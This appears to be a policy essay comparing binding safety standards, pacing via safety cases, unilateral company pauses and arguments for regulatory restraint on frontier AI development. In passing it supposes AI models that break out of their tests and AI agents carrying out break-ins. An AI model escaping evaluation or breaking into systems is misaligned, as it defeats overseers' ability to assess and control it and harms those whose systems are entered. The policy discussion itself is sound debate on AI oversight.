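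Binding standards would let companies continue development if they can show they are controlling the risks. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies say that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. A rule that applied to all of them would remove much of that competitive pressure. A law would also make it harder for companies to drop safety commitments without clear notice, as has happened under voluntary frameworks. Amodei proposes compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies and limits on how fast AI can improve itself. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that American states could exceed.

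Standards work only if the judgements behind them are sound. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to show convincingly that a dangerously capable model is safe. Auditors under commercial pressure might then approve models they do not understand. Westover also thinks that waiting for a model to fail its review may leave too little time to stop. If independent auditors often disagreed about the same model, or approved models that later broke out of their tests, that would be strong evidence for Westover's view. A government could check for such disagreement now by giving several teams the same model and comparing their verdicts.

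The case for restraint by developers is that society should have the ability to slow AI development before it knows whether it will need to. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, lists this ability among three things that make AI development safer, along with progress in safety research and good risk assessment. The employees' statement likewise asks governments to develop the tools for slowing down, but does not call for an immediate slowdown. IFP proposes shifting people and computing power from automated AI research to safety or wider use of AI, but only once that research crosses a danger threshold.

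One company could also pause first. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that the company stop capabilities research, move staff to safety and product work, and resume if its pause does not lead others to stop. The company would risk only part of its lead. The argument for pausing would weaken if rivals used the time to catch up, or if the company's safety research produced nothing it could not have achieved without pausing.

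Some people want governments to show restraint instead. Sarma and colleagues argue that regulating too early can favour large companies over start-ups, hold back defensive uses of AI, and discourage research without anyone noticing the loss. People can also justify almost any amount of spending on safety by pointing to a possible catastrophe. The case for restraint is strongest against measures that are expensive or hard to reverse. It would weaken if compulsory testing and reporting proved cheap and start-ups continued to enter the market. It would also weaken if AI agents carried out more break-ins that companies had promised to prevent, because it relies on developers to control their models without being forced to.
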